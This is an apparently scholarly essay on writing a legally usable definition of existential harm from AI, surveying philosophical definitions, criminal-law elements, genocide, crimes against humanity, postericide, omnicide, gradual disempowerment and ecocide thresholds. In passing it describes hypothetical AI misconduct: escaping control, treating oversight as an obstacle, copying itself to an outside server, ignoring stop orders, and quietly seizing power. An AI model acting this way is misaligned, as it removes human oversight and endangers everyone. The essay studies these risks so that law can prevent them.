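# Writing a legally usable definition of existential harm from AI

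## What existential harm is and what a law needs from a definition

Existential harm is damage from which humanity as a whole cannot recover, including human extinction and an irreversible loss of civilization or of human control over the future. Philosophers developed the idea to compare dangers such as nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced machines, and worry about artificial intelligence has since brought it into politics. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, cites a 2023 open letter in which many leading technologists declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The review also reports that many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely. Before legislators reach the scientific question, they have to define the term more precisely than an essay would, because a statute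 must settle who owes a duty and who may go to prison.

### The philosophers' definitions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the term "existential risk" its present sense. It sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while genocide is local but terminal, because the people it destroys does not come back. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) kept this structure but reworded the definition, so that an existential risk threatens either the premature end of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an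 existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could come through extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can change.

Other writers use the words more loosely. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), finds that the term more often refers to extinction alone in the literature. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* adds that people frequently say "existential risk" when they mean the catastrophe itself. These ambiguities matter more in a statute than in an essay. The law would cover a permanent dictatorship only if the term includes more than extinction, and a prosecutor would have to prove either a disaster or the chance of one, depending on which the term means.

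Unlike existential harm, catastrophic harm leaves humanity alive and able to recover, though it may be immense. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, by ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures, and the world's population went on growing. An example of existential harm, also from ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, would be a highly capable AI system that escapes human control, treats oversight as an obstacle and alters the earth's environment until nobody can live in it.

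A catastrophe can be defined by a numerical threshold, though writers choose different ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, which the 1918 influenza pandemic exceeded, and another of a tenth of the world's population, which it did not. A death toll short of everyone can't by itself show that a harm is existential, because the test is whether recovery remains possible. For that reason, Bostrom classed even a conventional world war as endurable. He also quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the death of everyone destroys all the generations to come. A law that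 followed this reasoning and punished only existential harm would not cover the killing of 99% of humanity if the survivors could rebuild.

### Why a court could not use these definitions

Bostrom and Ord wrote to help people set priorities, and some vagueness does little damage there. Ord acknowledges his: "I leave the thresholds vague." But a prosecutor must prove every element of a charge with evidence, and the key terms in their definitions make that impossible.

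"Potential" is the hardest of them. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if it means the best future still possible, almost nothing ever reduces it, since some remote chance of recovery nearly always remains. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. Most people concerned with existential risk would want to call that an existential catastrophe, but the best future is still possible, so a defence lawyer could use the 1% chance as a complete defence.

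Greaves prefers to read "potential" as expected value, which means taking the value of each possible future, multiplying it by its probability and adding up the results. In simplified form, an event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is its expected value if C happens, E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and α is some large fraction. C must destroy most of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. The formula is coherent, but a court could not apply it, because the judges would need a value and a probability for every possible future. The probabilities depend on whose evidence one uses and from what date. The judges would also have to choose α, and Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable.

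Bostrom counts it as existential harm if progress levels off far below what is achievable, for instance because a stable global regime blocks it, and Ord says the same of irrevocably renouncing further technical progress. Under these definitions, a treaty meant to prevent existential harm could itself cause it if the treaty halted technology for good.

"Permanent" looks more familiar to lawyers. Judges in injury cases regularly accept that a claimant will never walk again. They can do this because doctors have followed many patients with the same injury, but there is no comparable record of civilizations after a takeover. Greaves describes a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make its rule irreversible and only the inner circle knows. The harm is already complete, but everyone else rationally hopes for liberation because all the public evidence suggests that the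 regime could still fall.

The word "humanity" causes a different problem. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species Homo sapiens, and Greaves notes that Ord intends something similar. This makes sense in philosophy, because it need not be a loss if our remote descendants no longer belong to our species. In a statute about AI, however, this definition would give the defendant an argument. A developer whose systems had displaced the human race could reply that intelligent life from Earth was flourishing. Greaves accepts that a takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers have human-like intelligence and sentience, while Ord counts replacement by "machines incapable of feeling" as a dystopia. The verdict would therefore depend on whether the machines can feel, which nobody knows how to establish.

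Greaves observes that, of the definitions in the literature, only those based on extinction avoid value judgments altogether. A writer can replace evaluative words with a description of the cases that seem most important, but this usually makes the definition narrower, which a legislature has little choice but to accept.

### The parts of an offence

Someone drinks six pints of beer, drives home and kills a cyclist. Lawyers divide the crime into parts. The conduct is driving drunk, and the consequence is the cyclist's death. Causation connects the two. If the cyclist had died of a heart attack before the car arrived, the driver would still have committed an offence but would not have caused a death. The mental element, or mens rea, is what the driver intended, knew or disregarded. A driver who aimed at the cyclist is a murderer. One who felt drunk and drove anyway was reckless, and one who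 was drunk only because a stranger had spiked their lemonade may bear little or no guilt.

Legislators define some offences, such as drunk driving, without requiring a harmful result, so prosecutors do not have to prove causation. A drunk driver commits a crime even if nobody is hurt.

Existential harm makes both the consequence and the causal link hard to identify. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that such a catastrophe could unfold slowly, without any single event that people would recognise as a disaster. A prosecutor would then struggle to say when it happened, let alone which act caused it.

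### Four jobs for a definition

A law could use a definition of existential harm to define a crime, trigger a safety duty, trigger a duty to report, or establish civil liability. The law already responds to the danger of cars in all four ways: it punishes drunk drivers, requires manufacturers to fit working brakes, and requires drivers to report collisions and compensate the people they injure. How much doubt the definition can tolerate depends on which of these uses it serves.

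Criminal courts tolerate the least uncertainty. The prosecution must prove each part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and doubt about what the words mean helps the accused as much as doubt about the facts. If danger is part of the offence and experts put the chance that the model was ever dangerous at 30%, the defendant is acquitted.

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the defendant's fault more probably than not caused the loss. Judges also accept flexible standards such as "reasonable care", since the defendant risks losing money, not liberty. But civil liability requires someone who has suffered a loss and can sue for it, and extinction would leave no one to do so. Damages claims can therefore address existential harm only through smaller accidents that might come before it.

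A safety duty can apply before anyone has suffered a loss. A regulator can require precautions even against an event that will probably never occur, if the loss would be large enough. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that people may ignore the exact probability of a harm, once it is above a minimal level, if the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and the mechanism of harm is well understood, with the conditions for it building up. Climate change fits this test well, but AI fits it less well because, according to McKinnon, it is among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory. Legislators can avoid deciding how probable the harm must be by tying the duty to something they can count, as California's SB 53 does when it defines catastrophic risk by fixed figures for deaths and damage.

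Reports can rest on the weakest evidence, because a false alarm wastes little more than a few hours of work. An unexplained attempt by a model to copy itself to an outside server is worth reporting even if it turns out to be a software fault. But the wording of the trigger has to be plainer than for any other use of the definition. An engineer will apply it, perhaps at night and with a deadline of hours, and a duty to report "threats to humanity's potential" would not help them decide what to report.

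### The central difficulty

A treaty and a court already exist for crimes that concern the whole world. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has sat in The Hague since 2002 and tries individuals, never states or companies. It has jurisdiction over four crimes: genocide (which requires an intent to destroy a group), crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Campaigners want to add ecocide, severe damage to the environment, as a fifth. The ICC takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. Its position in 2026 is weak. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026), an Associated Press report, put its membership at 125 states, counted five withdrawals within a year and described American sanctions on a dozen of its staff. Any new crime would have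 to go through the Assembly of States Parties, the court's legislative body. The Assembly moved its 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have limited who could attend, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

Scholars have suggested crimes that would protect humanity as a whole. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, as an offence distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. Read literally, the offence requires the destruction itself, so nobody has committed the full crime until humanity is gone, and by then there is no prosecutor, judge or defendant. If humans lost control of their future but survived, they might still have courts, but those courts could not enforce a judgment against whoever or whatever had taken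 control. After a secret lock-in, nobody outside the inner circle would know that there was anything to prosecute. A definition that requires the harm to have already happened would therefore be unenforceable in all of these cases.

Most criminal law can and does wait for harm to occur. Legislators have improved the rules on cars, medicines and aircraft in response to accidents. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that this method fails for existential risks: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors."

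McKinnon proposes a crime of endangerment called postericide, which consists of "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Someone who acts this way commits the crime whether or not anybody dies. McKinnon compares it with drunk driving, and concedes that international criminal law, unlike domestic law, has no precedent for crimes of endangerment.

The comparison with drunk driving helps up to a point. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they have records of how often drivers at each level kill people. There are no such records for existential harm, and there never will be. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because he holds that risk depends on what people knew at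 the time. A prosecutor for endangerment might have to ask a court to accept the same reasoning and convict someone of creating a danger that never existed. A drunk driver who was in no danger of hitting anyone is still guilty, because drunk driving is a kind of act that is known to kill. The first atomic test did not belong to any such kind, and neither would the training of the first AI system able to take control from humans permanently.

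## Which harm the law should name

An endangerment offence still has to name the danger unless, as with drunk driving, everyone already knows what it is. A law about advanced AI could name at least four dangers: human extinction, the collapse of civilization, near extinction, and a lasting loss of human control. These overlap, but a prosecutor or regulator would need different evidence for each, and each leaves out something that worries people.

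### Four candidate harms

Extinction is the easiest harm to define, and the US Congress chose it when it wrote the term "existential risk" into federal law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of a defence authorization bill, defines the term as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". People can apply this definition without deciding what a good future would look like. No court would exist after extinction, so the proof would have to concern the potential for it. That proof might be laboratory data on how fast a pathogen spreads and how many people it kills, or records of what an AI system did in tests when it had the means to cause mass death. The definition leaves out a permanent dictatorship, however brutal, and a permanent loss of technology, as long as humanity survives.

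The same Act defines "global catastrophic risk" much more broadly, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The Covid-19 pandemic arguably qualifies. Congress could use such loose wording because the Act only tells federal officials to assess these risks and plan for them, and nobody can go to prison under it. A third term in the Act, "global catastrophic and existential threats", includes threats that could destroy critical infrastructure, so Congress has applied "existential" to dangers that need not threaten the species.

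If civilization collapsed, surviving investigators could count the dead and show that governments, power grids and harvests had failed across the world. They would find it much harder to prove that civilization could never recover, but without that requirement the definition would also cover temporary collapses. Past collapses offer little evidence on this, because other societies survived elsewhere. A definition based on collapse would also exclude disasters in which basic services kept running, as they might if an AI system took power quietly and had reason to maintain them.

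In near extinction, some people are still alive, but something is happening that would kill them too. Demographers could testify to the numbers, and epidemiologists or climate scientists to whatever was killing people. Near extinction also does not cover loss of control. McKinnon, who based a proposed crime on near extinction, acknowledges that a tyrannical world government could damage human security on the same scale, but treats near extinction as a distinct case.

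Lasting loss of human control is the candidate most clearly specific to AI. If the loss concerns one AI system, the evidence can be simple, such as logs showing that the system carried on after its operators ordered it to stop. If it concerns humanity as a whole, someone would have to show that no government, electorate or rebellion could ever regain control. A definition based on loss of control also leaves out every disaster in which people stay in charge, such as one where someone uses an obedient AI system to design a plague.

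### The groups that genocide law protects

The states that negotiated the Genocide Convention in 1948 also had to decide whose destruction would count. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", had a broad concept in mind. *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide* (Minakov, 2026) describes it as the destruction of a people's "national pattern", including the culture and the ties between generations that keep a people in existence. Lemkin and two other experts helped the UN Secretariat with the first draft, which covered cultural as well as physical and biological genocide. The final definition is "a much-reduced version" of that draft, according to the United Nations' short history of the drafting, *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*.

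Under that final definition, genocide consists of killing or one of four other acts, such as preventing births or forcibly transferring children, with intent to destroy "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such", in whole or in part. The list of groups is closed, so judges cannot add a fifth kind. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* explains that an intent only to destroy a culture or disperse a group is not enough. A law against existential harm based on this model would protect people's lives but not how they live, so it could fail to cover people who lost control of their future but little else.

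The Genocide Convention came close to protecting political groups. The General Assembly mentioned them in its first resolution on genocide in 1946, and the committee negotiating the Convention at first voted to include them, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. Opponents had objected that this would hamper governments in dealing with subversive movements at home. The United States, which had been the main supporter of including them, then asked the committee to take them out because many states would otherwise refuse to join. The committee agreed by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. According to a United Nations record of the debate, the American delegate later said that the United States had given way to win unanimous approval and had been surprised when the Soviet Union abstained. States with nuclear weapons or large AI industries could put the same pressure on negotiators of a treaty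 on existential harm.

The words "as such" came from a dispute about motive. An earlier draft required killers to act on grounds of their victims' origin, belief or opinion, and some delegates feared that defendants would escape by claiming a different motive. Venezuela proposed "as such" instead. At the meeting on 18 October, France asked for "by reason of its nature", which the chairman thought had the same meaning but was clearer (United Nations, 1948). Venezuela's wording was kept. In 2004 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda held that a perpetrator may have other motives too, but must attack the victims because they belong to the group.

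### Would killing everyone be genocide?

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus, intending to kill every human being. The case for calling this genocide is that the virus would destroy every national, ethnical, racial and religious group. The killer knows this and wants it, since wanting nobody to survive includes wanting no Brazilians and no Buddhists to survive. It would also be odd if genocide covered killing one people but not killing all of them.

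The case against relies on the words "as such". The killer attacks Brazilians because they are human, not because they are Brazilian. According to the United Nations page, perpetrators of genocide pick their victims deliberately, for their real or perceived membership of a protected group. Humanity is not such a group, because it has no outsiders. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, addressed a similar question in 2007, when Bosnia argued that Serbia had tried to destroy the "non-Serb" population. The judges answered that a protected group needs a positive identity of its own.

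The case against counting the killing of everyone as genocide is stronger. Excluding it is odd, but that is a reason to change the law, which judges may not do during a trial. The Rome Statute requires them to construe crimes strictly and not to extend a definition by analogy. Killing everyone would involve genocide only in particular circumstances. For example, if someone designed a virus to destroy one people and it then spread to the rest of the world, the crime against that people would be genocide, but that charge might cover only one in a thousand of the dead.

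### Crimes against humanity

English uses "humanity" both for the human species and for being humane. German has a separate word for each, and its term for crimes against humanity, *Verbrechen gegen die Menschlichkeit*, uses the word for humaneness. The offence is therefore less about the species than its English name suggests. Under the Rome Statute, it consists of murder, extermination, torture and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack "directed against any civilian population". The attack must follow a policy of a state or an organization.

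The deliberate virus fits extermination, a crime against humanity, better than it fits genocide. The prosecution need not show that the killer chose the victims for their nationality or religion, the world's population is overwhelmingly civilian, and an attack on everyone is widespread. The Statute's definition of extermination mentions destroying "part of a population", but a court is very unlikely to accept that killing everyone is therefore lawful.

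The attack and policy requirements are the hard ones to meet. International judges have read "directed against" to mean that civilians must be the primary target. A company whose AI system escapes and kills people has not directed an attack at anyone, even if its managers ignored every warning. A lone biologist who tries to kill everyone out of hatred does direct an attack, but not under the policy of a state or organization. In a 2010 case about violence after Kenya's elections, ICC judges disagreed about what counts as an organization. The majority thought that any group able to violate basic human values on a large scale could qualify, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul thought it had to resemble a state. An AI company might pass the majority's test, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that it had a policy of attacking civilians, which few companies have.

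These definitions are now open to negotiation. Wetzel (2026) notes in *In Ergänzung zu Rom* that there are treaties on genocide, torture and slavery, but none that deals only with crimes against humanity. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to write one. The conference will work from 2019 draft articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which took its definition from the Rome Statute. A preparatory committee met in January 2026, and the UN plans for it to meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027. The conference will sit for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Wetzel reports that more than 80 states spoke in a debate on the project in October 2026.

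Delegates in January suggested adding many crimes to the treaty, including gender apartheid, starvation, colonial crimes and environmental harm, but not extinction, according to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026). Germany and Liechtenstein support the treaty but seemed reluctant to add any crimes. Russia challenged the election of the chair less than five minutes into the session. Governments then had until 30 April to submit amendments, and Lord, McInnes and colleagues (2026) counted 64 in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?*

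For existential harm, the draft's duty to prevent may matter more than its list of crimes, because it applies before anyone has died. States disagree widely about this duty. Pezzano (2026), in *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes Against Humanity*, reports that Colombia wants to add a standard of due diligence and that five Nordic countries want a committee that could bring urgent cases to the General Assembly. Japan would delete the paragraph containing the general duty, which it considers a repetition of other articles. Iran would have states merely "consider" working together on prevention. If states could decide for themselves whether to prevent the listed crimes, a wider list would be of limited use against extinction.

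### Postericide

Postericide, McKinnon's proposed endangerment crime, needs no target group and no attack. Most of the work lies in deciding what "near extinction" means.

McKinnon concludes that whether humanity is near extinction depends on whether an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that would wipe out the species if it continued. The process might kill people a few at a time or end in a single event that kills them all. McKinnon shows that neither the number of people left nor the time left is enough to define near extinction. The ancestors of everyone alive today may once have numbered between 2,000 and 5,000, and disease could easily have wiped them out, but they survived for millennia without their end being imminent. If a physics experiment were going to destroy the earth tomorrow, humanity would be near extinction today with billions of people alive. A tiny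 population might even be safe if a benevolent AI system looked after its reproduction.

The test gives investigators something to look for. In Parfit's war that kills 99% of humanity, about 80 million people survive, far more than the species needs to reproduce. They are near extinction if soot still blocks the sun and they are starving, but not if their crops grow again.

The conduct element is an act that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse. Scientists can describe the mechanism in some detail for greenhouse gases or nuclear weapons but not yet for AI, so the prosecutor in an AI case would have to prove a disputed theory before proving anything about the defendant.

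McKinnon expects that states and multinational companies would commit most postericide, although only individuals would stand trial. One of her examples shows how hard it could be to choose the defendants. A fossil fuel company quietly funds research on cooling the planet with reflective particles. In 2100 desperate governments pay the company to use the technology, and it works. Within 50 years the company goes bankrupt, the particle releases stop and temperatures rise rapidly by several degrees. The defendants might include the scientists, the executives, the ministers who paid or whoever let the company fail. McKinnon says the example is not meant to show who is at fault, and she leaves how groups commit the crime to later work.

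The mental element is intention or recklessness, which makes postericide unusual among international crimes.

McKinnon bases the wrong on harm to human security, because people in a state of near extinction would lack food, health and safety, and could not count on having them tomorrow. She does not base it on the value of future generations because she doubts that international criminal law could accommodate arguments about lost knowledge or lost meaning. Her choice is tactically sound, since existing criminal law already protects people from hunger and violence. But it makes sudden extinction an awkward case, because if an AI system killed everyone instantly and painlessly, nobody would go hungry or be afraid. McKinnon could answer that people with no tomorrow are insecure whether or not they know it.

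One objection comes from the philosopher Larry May, who argues that a crime harms humanity as a whole only if the perpetrators attack people for belonging to some smaller group, such as a religion. On this view, an attack on everybody would not be an attack on humanity, although May allows exceptions such as the bombing of Hiroshima. McKinnon rejects this part of May's theory. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman argue that violations of basic rights can be international crimes if they are widespread or systematic, whoever the victims are, and near extinction would certainly be widespread. McKinnon's answer is convincing, but it defends the crime in principle, and she has two practical doubts. A new crime might weaken international criminal law further, and the people endangering humanity might respond by hiding what they do. AI developers could do so easily, because much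 of the evidence is on their own servers.

Before postericide was proposed, *Crimes against Future Generations* (Jodoin, 2010) suggested protecting people who do not exist yet by criminalizing acts that severely damage the long-term health, safety or means of survival of groups of people. This crime would cover the poisoning of a river basin, which postericide would not, but prosecutors would not have to show any danger to the human species.

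### Omnicide

*International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, and calls for a separate convention on it. The paper argues that the convention is urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could soon allow many states and private actors to cause extinction on their own.

A separate crime would be useful even though anyone who tries to kill everyone is already guilty of attempted murder. Each country decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction over a murder charge, and crimes against humanity don't cover a lone attacker with no organization. A convention could oblige every state to pass the same law and hand over suspects, as existing treaties do for hijackers.

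Deterrence is a weaker point. A prison sentence will not deter a person who wants everyone dead, including themselves. But such a person usually needs money, suppliers and colleagues, and the people who provide that help may be less willing to die and more afraid of prison.

Nuclear weapons raise a harder problem. A government that threatens a full nuclear exchange is arguably threatening omnicide, and the states with the largest arsenals would not sign a treaty that made their defence policy a crime. The drafters could exempt nuclear weapons, but the treaty would then exclude one of the few existing technologies that might cause omnicide. In 1948 the committee left political groups out of the Genocide Convention to secure agreement, and a convention on omnicide would probably need a similar exemption.

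The objection that matters most for AI is that omnicide requires intent. Developers who worry about extinction do not want it to happen. If their work caused it, the reason would be haste, competition or a mistake, and the crime would cover none of these. Supporters can reply that omnicide is meant for deliberate killers and that a second offence, comparable to manslaughter, could deal with the rest. Postericide could serve as that second offence, and it would then be the crime AI developers mostly had to worry about.

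### A harm with no single event

Both proposals assume that somebody does something dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require this. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people, as employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work, fund the state and produce the culture, those institutions can drift away from what people want without much harm to themselves. The effects reinforce each other. Companies that depend on AI lobby for laws that suit them, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI systems may not object. People could permanently lose their influence without any AI system rebelling or any dictator taking over.

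Gradual loss of control to AI meets none of the elements of a crime. The conduct consists of millions of lawful choices, such as replacing an accounts department with software, and control is not lost on any identifiable date. No single decision causes the loss, because it would have happened without that decision. Nobody intended it, and nobody could have foreseen much of it from their own share.

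McKinnon discusses a parallel case in which most people freely decide not to have children and humanity dwindles towards extinction. She finds no good way to say that each childless person violated a duty, since that would imply a duty to procreate. She also holds that ordinary people who have burned fuel since 1750 did nothing wrong, even if the climate turns catastrophic. Someone who buys an AI assistant is in much the same position.

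A law can still name a harm that nobody in particular causes. No single event or culprit causes climate change either, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 states set a measurable goal of holding global warming well below 2°C. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements of disempowerment, such as the share of national income that goes to AI systems instead of to workers or owners of capital. But a high share would not prove disempowerment, since voters might be content to tax AI systems and live on the proceeds.

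Failed attempts to reverse course would be better evidence. For example, a parliament might vote to take an AI system out of the management of welfare payments, and two years later the system might still be running them because nobody else knows how. Since the vote is dated and the failure leaves documents, an auditor could count such cases and check whether they become more common. A court that had to interpret "disempowerment of humanity", a phrase in one US bill, would need evidence of roughly this kind. A few failures would not be enough for the court to call the disempowerment permanent, but a legislature could require governments to record them long before anyone had to decide that question.

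The records would rarely identify a criminal, because most failures of this sort would come from neglect, as when a ministry lets its experienced staff retire and does not replace them. But if an official secretly removed the off switch, knowing that parliament wanted to keep the power to switch the system off, that would be an identifiable act on a particular day, and a criminal law could name it.

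## How large, widespread and lasting the harm must be

A criminal law can specify an act, such as an official secretly removing a computer's off switch, but losing control of one welfare computer does not endanger humanity. Drafters of a law on existential harm therefore have to specify how much harm counts. They can use words such as "severe" or "widespread" and leave judges to apply them, or they can set a minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. Environmental treaties mostly use words, while American AI statutes mostly use numbers.

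### "Or" and "and"

The usual terms for measuring environmental harm come from the 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which states negotiated after American forces sprayed defoliants over the forests of Vietnam. ENMOD forbids member states to attack one another by manipulating natural processes, for instance by setting off a tsunami, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Because of the "or", meeting any one of the three criteria is enough.

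The negotiators also agreed on what each word meant. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. "Severe" means serious harm or disruption to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets. Harm across an area the size of Malta, which is 316 square kilometres, would be about large enough to count as widespread, and the loss of one harvest would last long enough to count as long-lasting. These definitions are in the record of the negotiations, not in the treaty itself, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

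A year later, the negotiators of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which protects the victims of wars between states, chose almost the same words but joined them with "and". The Protocol bans methods of warfare that are intended or likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", so the damage must meet all three conditions. The background documents also set the thresholds far higher than ENMOD's, with "widespread" meaning thousands of square kilometres and "long-term" meaning decades. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization, draws the same contrast with ENMOD.

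Suppose an army sets off a tsunami that floods 500 square kilometres of farmland with seawater and ruins two years of harvests. The damage meets all three of ENMOD's tests, though meeting one would be enough. Under Additional Protocol I, the damage covers too small an area and doesn't last long enough to qualify, however many people go hungry.

ENMOD's low harm threshold has not made it a powerful treaty, because it covers only attacks that use the environment as a weapon, and most lawyers have taken "environmental modification techniques" to mean futuristic methods that no army has. A low threshold achieves little if the law defines the prohibited conduct too narrowly.

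The Rome Statute followed the Protocol in 1998. It made it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, if that damage is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The crime exists only in wars between states, so a company that poisons a river in peacetime cannot commit it.

### The ecocide panel's definition

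The word "ecocide" is older than either treaty. Arthur Galston, an American biologist, seems to have used it first, at a 1970 Washington conference on war, and the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme took it up at the UN's environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. The lawyer Richard Falk drafted an ecocide convention in 1973. In 1985 Benjamin Whitaker, reviewing the law of genocide for the UN, suggested adding ecocide to the definition of genocide, but a UN sub-commission rejected the idea.

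The British lawyer Polly Higgins did much to revive the campaign. In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation asked twelve lawyers, led by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow, to write a definition of ecocide that would fit into the Rome Statute, and they finished in June 2021. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the ...". Such acts count as ecocide even if the damage does not happen. The environment means the earth, including its living things, ice, rock, water and air, as well as outer space.

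The panel deliberately set its threshold between those of the two treaties. It thought ENMOD's "or" made the threshold too low, because harm that is not severe should never count as ecocide. It also thought the Protocol's "and" made the threshold too high, because it would exclude severe harm that lasts for centuries but only in one valley, or that affects a continent for only a few years.

Its definitions of the three words avoid figures altogether:

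- "Severe" damage means very serious harm or disruption to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
- "Widespread" damage extends beyond a limited area, crosses a state boundary, or affects "an entire ecosystem or species or a large number of human beings".
- "Long-term" damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable period.

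The lawyers dropped numerical thresholds for area and duration. They reasoned that a minimum area would exclude a poisoning that harmed thousands of people in one city, and would make little sense for parts of the climate system, which have no edges to measure. As a minimum duration, they found a season probably too short, decades possibly too long, and both somewhat arbitrary.

Other lawyers would have required all three. Killean's *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* reports two opposite views. The scholar Tara Smith thinks the three-part test is too demanding to protect the environment in war but perhaps right for ecocide, while a member of the panel thinks it is right for military attacks and too demanding for ecocide. Smith's view has some merit, since international crimes are supposed to be among the worst things people do. But the panel's text governs acts before their consequences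 are known, and a prosecutor who had to show all three in advance would rarely succeed.

The panel's wording describes human extinction better than that of either treaty, although the panel was not trying to define extinction. Homo sapiens is a species, so harm to everyone is "widespread" whatever area it covers. If an AI system altered the atmosphere until people could not breathe it, the damage would be severe, widespread and long-term, and anyone who had knowingly created that danger by an unlawful or wanton act would be guilty of ecocide. An engineered virus that killed every human being and nothing else is a harder case. People are part of the biosphere, so a prosecutor could argue that their deaths are damage to the environment. A judge who construed the crime strictly might answer that killing people is not environmental damage.

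A law on existential harm most needs the word "irreversible" from the panel's text. Under that text, a prosecutor doesn't have to wait to see whether the damage lasts, because the test is what was likely when the defendant acted. But the text also covers damage that nature cannot repair in a reasonable time, and that standard is far too weak for existential harm. An oil spill that takes forty years to disperse could meet it, though humanity would survive. The standard also refers to natural recovery, whereas a society that lost control of its machines would recover only if people took control back. A drafter would therefore need to say whose efforts count and how long they have.

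Killean also asks whether some harms are so grave that expected benefits should not count. The panel's text defines "wanton" as disregarding damage that is clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits, so a defendant acting lawfully can point to those benefits. Additional Protocol I allows no such comparison. Killean suggests a tiered approach, with an absolute ban on harms such as wiping out a species, while lesser harms would be weighed against their benefits. The case for an absolute ban is surely at least as good when the species is our own. Without one, a developer on trial for risking extinction could cite the diseases that AI might cure as a defence.

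### Where ecocide stands in December 2026

In September 2024 Vanuatu proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, with Fiji and Samoa as co-sponsors. The Democratic Republic of Congo later joined them, according to Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*. The proposal, reproduced in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), copies the panel's definition word for word. Vanuatu added draft "elements", a checklist of what a prosecutor would have to prove. Under these elements, a person's acts or omissions can be cumulative, so several small discharges by one defendant could add up to one crime.

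Amending the Statute takes a two-thirds majority, and each state then decides whether to ratify the amendment. Under the rule for new crimes, the ICC could not try ecocide committed by a member state's nationals or on its territory if that state had not accepted the amendment. An oil exporter that lost the vote could therefore shield its executives from ICC prosecution for ecocide by not ratifying.

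The Working Group has given most of its attention to the crime of aggression rather than ecocide, according to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*. Even the aggression amendment is moving slowly, and the Assembly of States Parties has scheduled a special session to consider it in 2029. Ecocide was still only a proposal when the Assembly's annual session opened on 30 November 2026. The organizers had already cut that session from 11 days to eight, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026).

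Two alternatives are also under discussion. The ICC's prosecutors have published a policy on pursuing environmental damage under the four existing crimes. The head of Stop Ecocide International, the campaign behind the amendment, says this policy cannot cover reckless harm in peacetime. Rohini Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to add "environmental destruction" to the list of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors would then presumably have to prove an attack on a civilian population, as they do for every other crime on that list, and few polluters carry out such attacks.

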